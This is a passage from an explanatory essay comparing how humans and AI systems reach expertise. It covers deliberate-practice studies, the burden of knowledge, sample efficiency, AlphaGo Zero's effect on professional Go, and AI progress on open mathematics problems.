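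Xu and colleagues base their comparison with human expertise on a 1981 study of physics students and physicists. The students grouped problems by appearance, putting all the inclined planes together, while the physicists grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues infer that experts reorganise their knowledge as well as add to it, and that an agent can't make such a reorganisation last unless something in the agent itself changes.

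They also give a mathematical argument about combining ideas. Suppose an agent has to deal with pairs drawn from k concepts and wants to get a proportion t of all the pairs right. It answers correctly whenever its notes cover a pair, and gets a proportion a of the other pairs right. When a is lower than t, the number of pairs its notes must cover is at least:

((t − a) / (1 − a)) · k(k − 1) / 2

If a company has 100 unusual contract clauses, they can affect each other in 4,950 pairs. A legal agent that gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right and needs 90% overall must have notes on three quarters of the pairs, or 3,713. With 200 clauses, it needs notes on 14,925. A learner that worked out the general rule for combining clauses might need far fewer examples, because the number would depend mainly on how complicated the rule was.

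The argument fails if the agent can work out the rule from its notes, or if someone writes the rule down for it. If it then gets 90% of unfamiliar pairs right, the formula gives zero, so the agent doesn't need notes on any particular number of pairs. Xu and colleagues accept this, so their mathematics shows only that notes are inefficient when a model is bad at generalising from them.

Experimental results are mixed. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, especially on new types of question. But they cite a 2023 study in which models generalised about equally well from a few examples whether they saw them in the context window or were trained on them. None of the studies in the paper tested the frozen novice effect on a leading model with equal computing power for both methods.

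The word "novice" is also misleading. If a doctor lost the ability to form new memories on the day she qualified but kept excellent notes, she might struggle with a treatment invented ten years later, but she would still know medicine. A language model with fixed weights is in a similar position, and its training may have covered far more than any medical school teaches.

### Adding another kind of memory

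Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models lack explicit memory, which lets people store a fact or event after one exposure. People also have implicit memory, which builds habits and skills through repetition. Park thinks training a language model resembles implicit memory, since the weights change slightly after each example and knowledge is spread across many weights.

Explicit memory depends on the hippocampus, which quickly stores individual events. One part of it, the dentate gyrus, responds to each experience with a small set of active neurons, so similar experiences overlap less and interfere less with each other. Another part, CA3, links those neurons together, so a partial reminder, such as the word "summer", can bring back a whole memory of a beach. Park wants artificial learners to have something that can do both of these things.

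This would be useful for an agent that has to remember what happened last week. Park's stronger claim is that planning and symbolic reasoning can't come from implicit learning alone. That is much harder to defend, because language models have no hippocampus and already produce new mathematical proofs. Park replies that a model can follow learned rules without understanding them, like someone using an abacus. Even if that is true, producing a correct proof is still expert performance.

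Engineers can already change a model's weights after its release by editing thousands of individual facts, training small add-on networks, or letting some of the weights change while the model is working. Xu and colleagues still consider reliable continual updating of leading models an unsolved problem. The updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, and it is hard to know which experiences are worth learning from. If an attacker plants false information in an agent's notes, someone can find and delete it, but the information may be much harder to remove once it has changed the weights.

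Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. Agents would keep recent or private information as notes and transfer only selected lessons to their weights, with saved copies in case an update goes wrong. They also propose a test of whether the weight updates are needed. Agents would study a set of concepts one at a time over many sessions, then answer questions that combine them. If agents with notes alone did as well as agents with updated weights, given the same experience and computing power, notes would be enough for that field.

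Even without such updates, a model's weights stay frozen only until the next version, which developers can train on what thousands of agents recorded while using the old one.

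## What it costs to become an expert

Training a new version of a language model takes an enormous amount of text and computing power. A person can become an expert with far less text but needs many years, partly because people can concentrate on practice for only a few hours a day.

### The violinists of West Berlin

The best-known measurements of what it takes for a person to become an expert come from Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to name violin students who might become international soloists. Ten of these students took part, along with ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. Their average age was 23. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised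 alone in every year since they started, and then kept a diary for a week.

In a study by Ericsson and colleagues, the best violinists had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average by the age of 18. This was more than twice as long as the future music teachers, with the good violinists in between. The researchers concluded that past and current practice largely accounts for differences in performance, and they gave innate talent almost no role.

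The diaries show how demanding the practice was. The two better groups practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, weekends included, in sessions that averaged 80 minutes. They slept almost an hour a day more than the future teachers and took more naps. Nearly all the students rated practising alone as the most useful thing they did, but they found it much more tiring than playing for fun.

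Practising all day would not make people improve much faster. Ericsson and colleagues cite studies that compared training sessions of one to eight hours a day. Extra practice helped less after two hours, and essentially not at all after four. This seems to be a limit on what people can keep up for months, since they can do more for a few days. In early experiments, people multiplied numbers in their heads for 12 hours a day and hardly got worse at it, but they found it so unpleasant that it would have been very hard to continue beyond four days.

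At a maximum of four hours a day with no days off, 10,000 hours of practice takes almost seven years. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* made that number famous as the "10,000-hour rule". Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reply that the research found nothing special about it. Ericsson estimates that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours, or 17 years at the same pace.

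Experts also have to practise to stay good. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study in which older professional pianists had practised alone for almost 58,000 hours, compared with 18,000 for young experts, yet played no better. Much of the older pianists' practice had only maintained their skill. Twelve hours a week of such practice adds up to about 18,000 hours in 29 years, as much as the young experts' total.

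### A second group of violinists

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group each student belonged to, and the students didn't know there were groups. The Berlin interviewers may have known, which could have influenced the answers.

| Group | Average hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Average hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
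|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

Most of Cleveland's best violinists had practised less than the average for the good group. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, because each had only 13 members and their members' hours varied widely. One of the best violinists had practised for under 4,000 hours by age 18 and another for almost 15,000.

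Macnamara and Maitra calculate that practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, or how much people differ, among the Cleveland students, compared with 48% in Berlin. The rest came from other causes or from measurement error. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from comparing the top two groups combined with the third. The Cleveland students had also entered far more competitions, and practice may matter less among more advanced players.

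In both cities, the least accomplished group had practised much less than the others. A violinist who practises little is therefore unlikely to reach the top groups, but extra practice doesn't reliably turn a good violinist into one of the best.

### How much practice explains in other fields

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies of practice and performance. They later corrected their results, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the new figures:

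| Field | Participants in the 2014 analysis | Variance explained by practice (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 24% |
| Music | 1,259 | 23% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | 1% |
| All fields | 11,135 | 14% |

Practice can be necessary even if it explains only a small percentage of the differences in people's performance. If every violinist in a study had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could have played without it. The figure for professions is also weak evidence because it comes from so few people.

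The amount of practice needed to become an expert varies a lot from person to person. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of a Buenos Aires chess club in which players had needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to become masters. At four hours a day, that is about two years for the fastest player and sixteen for the slowest. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had simply gone through periods of casual study.

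Practice also explained more of the variance when the task was predictable. In the original analysis, it accounted for 24% in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people learn most from experience when the cues in their field are reliable.

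Practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when someone had recorded the practice as it happened. Successful people may remember practicing more than they did, although the studies also differed in other ways.

### What counts as practice

Ericsson objected that most of these studies hadn't measured deliberate practice. In Ericsson and Harwell's definition, a qualified teacher sets goals for one learner, who works on them alone, gets immediate feedback and tries again. The meta-analysis included much looser activities, such as nursing students' hours in lectures and footballers' training with their teams.

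For one study of athletes, the total hours of practice even included time spent watching their sport on television. The state-level athletes had watched almost twice as much as the international ones, who had received eight times as much individual coaching. Adding these hours together hides this difference, which could matter a great deal. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* similarly objects that many of the studies didn't measure whether the practice was tailored to the individual.

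When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. People remember their past practice imperfectly, which weakens its apparent link with performance. To correct for this, researchers divide the explained share by the reliability of each measurement, where 1 means no error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed that estimates of practice have a reliability of 0.6. Hambrick and colleagues had used 0.8 in earlier work, and with that value the corrected figure falls to about 46%. Whether practice explains most of the variance therefore depends partly on the reliability of practice estimates, which is not well known.

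Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the definition. He rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice and some he had helped write. The Cleveland results also count against making a teacher part of the definition. Teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance there, slightly less than all practice alone.

Ericsson was right that the meta-analysis mixed very different activities, but his stricter selection doesn't show that practice is nearly everything. Both sides agree that expertise requires long training. They mainly disagree about why the same training takes some people further than others.

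### Early stars and late ones

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. They found that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. This suggests that total practice is not decisive, since if it were, children should start early and specialise.

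Among athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 82% never do so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals did not compete internationally as juniors. For every 100 junior internationals, there are therefore about 64 adult internationals, including 18 who competed at both levels. Those 18 are 12% of the roughly 146 different people in the two groups. The overlap is about as small between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten.

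Early success still predicts adult success. Athletes who compete internationally as juniors are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to do so as adults. But they make up less than 1% of young athletes, so most adult internationals come from the rest.

More surprisingly, the very best adults tended to be slower to start or advance than those just below them. World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less. They had also spent more time on other sports, typically two over nine years. Nobel laureates had taken longer to become professors than winners of a top national award, and had worked in more disciplines. Chess players who reached the world's top three had been rated 62 points lower at age 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth, although the two groups had only 15 and nine players.

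Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations. Children who try several activities may be more likely to find the one that suits them, may become better at learning in general, and may run less risk of injury or burnout.

But the pattern in practice hours could also arise if practice helps everyone equally. Suppose practice adds between zero and two points to performance, and a rare talent adds another three. National class requires two points and world class requires three. People without the talent reach national class only if they practise as much as possible, while people with it reach world class however little they practise. World-class performers will then have practised less on average, even though more practice would have improved their performance. This wouldn't explain why the best adults progressed more slowly when they were young, unless their talent emerged late.

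The review is therefore better evidence against choosing future champions in childhood than against practising hard. An academy that trains only the best 14-year-olds will spend most of its money on people who never reach the top as adults, and will miss most of those who do.

### The burden of knowledge

Becoming an expert can also require more learning from one generation to the next. A biologist today has far more to read than a biologist a century ago, although a violinist has much the same instrument to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, researchers must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly.

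If a field grows from ten years' worth of material to twenty, a newcomer can either study for twenty years or study half of the field for ten and then work with someone who knows the other half. Jones therefore expects researchers to start later, specialise more and work in larger teams.

Records of American inventors show all three trends. Each decade, the age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17%, and inventors became about 6% less likely to switch fields between patents. Scientific teams have grown too. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi reported that the average number of authors on a science and engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years.

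Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that Nobel laureates and other great inventors were about six years older when they made their breakthroughs at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. The age at which they began producing major work rose from about 23 to 31, and they didn't make up for it by producing more later in life. For someone who stops producing major work at 60, starting at 31 instead of 23 removes more than a fifth of the productive years.

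Other causes could explain some of this. Cheaper communication makes it easier to work in large teams, and a shortage of academic jobs can keep people in training for longer. But Jones's theory also makes a less obvious prediction, that inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge should specialise more but not start inventing later. If one field required extra years of study for the same reward, people would avoid it, so its inventors narrow their expertise instead. The patent data fit this prediction too.

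The burden doesn't have to grow forever, because teachers find better ways to explain old knowledge, as they did with the mathematics that Roger Bacon thought took decades to master. Still, Jones's data suggest that in recent decades new knowledge has arrived faster than teachers have condensed it.

If Güllich and colleagues are right about the value of varied experience, a future Nobel laureate may benefit from working in several disciplines, but each discipline now takes longer to learn. A machine can study thousands of fields at the same time if someone pays for the data and computing power.

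### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 95 million by the age of 13. Some children hear far fewer, but by that age almost all of them speak their first language fluently.

Companies generally don't reveal how much text they use to train their strongest models, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so that is roughly 27 trillion words, or 280,000 times as many as the child hears. At 20,000 words a day, hearing them all would take 3.7 million years.

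This exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, because Qwen3 learned much more than one language. Its training text covered 119 languages and dialects, as well as programming, science and law. A fairer comparison is with an adult specialist. Someone who hears those 95 million words in childhood and then reads for four hours a day for 25 years, at 250 words a minute, takes in about 640 million words. The model still gets 42,000 times as many. But if its text were divided equally among 1,000 fields, each field would get about 42 times as many words as the specialist. Much of the gap therefore reflects how many subjects the model covers, although a 42-fold difference is still large.

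Words are also only part of a child's experience. The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain around two megabytes per second. That comes to 115 terabytes, which is similar to the roughly 144 terabytes in Qwen3's training text at four bytes per token. However, one moment of vision is usually very similar to the next, and children who are born blind also learn to talk. Vision probably helps children understand the world, but it can't be the main reason they need so few words.

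### Training on a child's share

The BabyLM challenge tests how well language models can learn from amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. Since 2023, its organisers have invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Much of the text the organisers supply is transcribed speech and children's books.

Language models can learn grammar from far less text than companies normally use to train them. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report that the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and general language understanding, and the models trained on less text had still learned far fewer facts. Expertise in a field such as medicine requires facts that children's books don't contain.

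Two results from the second challenge, in 2024, bear on the comparison with children. GPT-BERT won by training both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, so a better method can get more from the same text. But the organisers also found that an entry's performance was strongly related to how much computation it used. Researchers were partly making up for missing text with more processing, for example by training on the same text repeatedly. None of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baseline models.

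For 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. This made the comparison with children fairer, since a child never hears a whole childhood's conversation again. Without that limit, results from the first two years overstate how much a model can learn from one pass through the text.

### What evolution had already taught

One objection to all these comparisons is that a child doesn't start from nothing. As Griffiths suggested, evolution was an earlier round of training. If we counted the experience of every ancestor, including animals that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, human learning might look much less efficient.

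But evolution can't have passed on most of that experience in detail. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so stores two bits, which means the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A language model with 3.1 billion weights could store as much, at the two bits per weight that Allen-Zhu measured. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so genes can't specify the strength of each one.

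The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argues that a short set of rules can still build very useful circuits, which is why many animals can do so much soon after birth. Evolution could therefore have given children a brain that learns language quickly without giving them any particular language. It gave nobody knowledge of chess openings or drug doses, so experts have to learn these in their own lifetimes.

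Because of this objection, directly comparing 95 million words with 27 trillion is misleading. One alternative is to treat a model's original training as its inheritance and measure how quickly it learns something new afterwards. This favors the model, whose weights already contain a great deal of medicine and law, whereas a baby knows neither. The comparison is fairer if the new task depends as little as possible on such knowledge.

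### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of that kind. It puts a person or an AI system into small, game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal. The player has to work them out by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything at random scores badly.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the environments in the test it launched that March, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. The models were very poor at learning a simple new game, even though they had been trained on more text than any person could read in a million years.

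By November, most of this gap had closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, but on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup includes the software around a model, which can affect what the model sees and how much it keeps from earlier moves. The 100% shows what the model can do with suitable software, so it isn't comparable to Claude's 79% on the standard setup, where Claude was ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points lower on the standard setup than on the adapted one, which suggests that it could already learn better than its standard result implied.

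These scores make it hard to argue that machines need thousands of times more experience than people for every new task. They don't show how much training the developers used to produce that ability, and the environments are much simpler than a profession because a game responds to every move, while a surgeon may wait months for feedback. But the best score on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, so the models' poor results in March didn't come from a permanent limit on what machines can learn.

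### One training run, many copies

A model's original training still takes a great deal of computation, but every copy can use the result. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and using it takes about two. Training on 36 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as using the model to process 108 trillion.

If an average task takes 100,000 tokens, training the model takes about as much computation as doing a billion tasks. Training therefore accounts for roughly half of the total computation after the first billion tasks, and only about 1% after 100 billion. The developers also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, but these costs don't increase with each copy of the model either.

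Training more human experts doesn't reduce the time each one needs to learn. A surgeon who trains for 15 years and then works for 30 spends a third of those 45 years learning, whether the country has ten surgeons or ten thousand. Many students can share books and good teachers, but each still has to do the practice. If Jones is right, each generation of researchers will also have to train for longer than the last.

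Developers may have to train a new model from scratch when knowledge changes, but only once per version. Researchers can't avoid the burden of knowledge so easily, because every newcomer has to catch up separately.

An advantage of training people separately is that they make different mistakes. If three doctors each misdiagnose 10% of cases independently, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8%. If three copies of a model with the same error rate all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong in 10%. Doctors often learn from the same textbooks, so their errors aren't fully independent, but they overlap less than the errors of identical copies.

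Copying a trained model is far faster than training a person through practice. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection carrying a gigabyte per second can copy in about 17 minutes. Training another thousand violinists to the level of Berlin's best 18-year-olds would take about 7.4 million hours of practice, with each violinist practicing no more than about four hours a day.

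## Where every result can be checked: Go, chess and mathematics

Copying a trained model is worthwhile only if the model is good. Finding that out takes years in many jobs, but it can take minutes in Go, chess and mathematics, because the rules determine who won a game and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Noisy or missing feedback therefore can't easily explain why people stop improving in these fields. If they start improving again when given a better way to learn, they hadn't reached a biological limit.

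### Learning Go from random moves

Early versions of AlphaGo began by studying thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero skipped this step and started by playing random moves against itself (Google DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how it improved.

For any position, the program's neural network gives each possible move a probability and forecasts who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the weights to reduce this error (leaving out a small penalty for large weights):

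(z − v)² − Σ π·ln(p)

Here z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move, p is the probability the network gave it and π is the share of the search that went to it. If the network gave a move 10% but 60% of the search went to it, training pushes the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The program always has mistakes to correct because its opponent improves at the same rate.

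AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. A professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000. After those three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A longer training run with a larger network took 40 days and about 30 million games.

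Go players, like chess players, have Elo ratings, and a player who is 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. Silver and colleagues put the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, after its 40 days, at 5,185. No human has ever passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player who trails by D points should win this share of games:

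1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, based on the 1,285-point gap between their ratings. That figure is rough because AlphaGo Zero got its rating by playing other programs. People would lose almost every game, so their results would be a poor measure of how far behind they are.

### Professional Go before and after 2016

AlphaGo's victory also gave psychologists a natural experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice. They scored each move as:

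100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the player scores 97.

The quality of professional Go play hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. An ordinary move improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain could total as much as 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

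Human brains didn't change in 2016, and the analysis allowed for differences between players, so an influx of more talented people can't easily explain the rise. At least part of the flat stretch was therefore a plateau that players could get past. They probably needed more detailed feedback to do so. Someone who loses after 200 moves often can't tell which move was to blame. Since 2017, players have been able to use a free program to score every move.

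One weakness is that KataGo is the judge, so a player who imitates such programs will score well even if the style doesn't suit people. But KataGo would beat all of these players, which makes it a better judge than any human.

### Copying moves or understanding them

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. To check, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Until AI arrived, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as other moves, and the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

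But each game has only one such move among the 60, so these moves account for about 3% of the total improvement. The rest came from moves that don't count as new under this definition, although most of them were also played in unfamiliar positions. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the data. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and players could not have memorised the best replies to positions that had never occurred.

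Two other checks support this. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved about as sharply. Replies played just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line also improved about as sharply. Players had apparently learned something general about which moves are good.

Go players also copied the machines' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's more and more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017.

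The best evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement comes from South Korea. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Go players in the Korean Army who couldn't use the new programs. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but it is hard to explain the whole difference that way.

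Better feedback started a new learning curve, which soon flattened as the old one had. In another study that Bilalić and colleagues describe, the quality of Go moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. The studies measured quality differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

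### Why chess had no sudden jump

In elite chess, by contrast, the quality of play improved fairly steadily over four decades. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci found this by comparing over 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the choices of chess engines. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, and the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players.

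This probably reflects when players first had strong programs to learn from. Chess programs improved gradually, and by the late 1990s they rivalled the best players in the world. Go professionals had no comparable program until 2016, then got one far stronger than they were. By the time neural-network engines appeared in chess, players had been checking their moves with superhuman engines for over a decade.

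Earlier evidence fits this explanation. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study which found that in the 1980s West German players, who had chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, most of whom had none. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell by only two months between 1958 and 1991, then by almost three years between 1991 and 2002. But the internet arrived during the same period and gave young players access to millions of games, so engines don't explain all of the improvement.

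### What still separates people from programs

The best human players still lose to Go programs, even after years of studying with them. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this could be explained by how closely the fights on a board depend on each other.

They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. The link between two points is strong if a stone placed elsewhere tends to change the likely ownership of both. They then calculated the network's largest eigenvalue, which rises when many points affect each other at once, and called it strategic tension. For six groups with links of strength 1, the tension is 1 if the groups are linked only in three separate pairs and 5 if every group is linked to every other.

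Professional Go games have had more tension since 2016 than before, and their tension is now close to that of games by Leela Zero, a superhuman program. But tension began rising around 2008, when weaker programs were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling at a high level. Players' style therefore began to change well before Shin and colleagues saw any clear rise in quality. Tension doesn't measure skill, since random moves produced more of it than professional play did.

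In evenly balanced positions, people make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates stay low. People have learned to enter complicated positions but still have trouble calculating what happens in them. Limited working memory could explain this difficulty.

AlphaGo Zero is a more direct test of how much calculation matters. When Silver and colleagues had its network choose moves without searching ahead, the program's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. That drop of over 2,000 points is larger than the gap between the full program and the best human. The network had learned from search, so knowledge and calculation aren't fully separable. Still, the result suggests that a professional could absorb all the network's intuition and remain far behind the program, so the part of the human limit that comes from calculation is probably biological.

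Go programs have not been better than humans in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that human players could exploit a weakness involving circular groups of stones. One of its authors, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program this way.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

If some of the gap comes from knowledge, people might be able to close that part. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learned chess by playing itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, then teach them to grandmasters.

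They started with positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one sequence of moves to another. A neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, that gave the preferred sequence a higher score at every step:

v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Many choices of v would satisfy this condition, so the researchers used a method that favours a v made up mostly of zeros. Each v stood for a possible concept.

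They then kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program choose better moves and human games didn't already capture it well. One of the remaining concepts involved switching play from one side of the board to the other. In the example, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the far side.

Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, took part. They solved some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on the same concepts, and then tried new ones. The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores:

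| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging because players at this level have little left to learn from ordinary coaching. But each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If these were divided equally among the three stages, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and five of the extra eleven came from the player who had started at zero. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

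Schut and colleagues suspect that people rule out useful ideas too early because they have learned from experience which ideas usually belong in which positions. This resembles the Einstellung effect, in which chess players missed a short win because they saw a familiar one. If Schut and colleagues are right, examples from a machine could help experts notice options they overlook because of their training.

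Some machine knowledge may be harder to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain ideas people lack words for, or they might just have dropped information the network no longer needed. The accuracy scores can't distinguish these explanations.

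### Open problems in mathematics

One measure of progress in mathematics is which open problems get solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems, working alone or with people, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

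On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage that no AI company chose them, but it measures fame rather than difficulty. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls counting solutions from existing lists a crude measure. Lists can also change for clerical reasons. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but their solutions had only recently been found or verified. Still, such errors are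 far too small to explain a rise from at most four famous problems solved a year to 32 in six months.

The largest batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model solved or partly solved 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems, using about three hours of ordinary computing per result. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

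Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. A fast machine might find those by trying many cases, but proving that a claim holds in every case requires an argument. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the past decade. Speed at trial and error therefore doesn't explain most of the machines' success.

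Breadth of knowledge may explain more of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that mathematicians tend to reuse a few favourite tricks. His own trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thought could hardly have been less related. One of the October papers, on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. These are only two examples, but Jones's burden of knowledge would predict them, since specialists can easily miss useful combinations.

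### How proof checking gives feedback

A solution can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems for which a program can test any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. There are far too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

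Most theorems don't have answers like this, so the computer has to check the argument. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from the axioms or from something already proved. Lean accepts the proof or reports where it fails, much as a Go program that scores each move shows where a player went wrong. A model can then repair the faulty step and try again, and developers can reward it during training for proofs that pass.

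Writing proofs in a form that a computer can check used to take so long that few people bothered. AI can now translate many ordinary proofs into this form, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November 2026. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's October results. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take more than five years.

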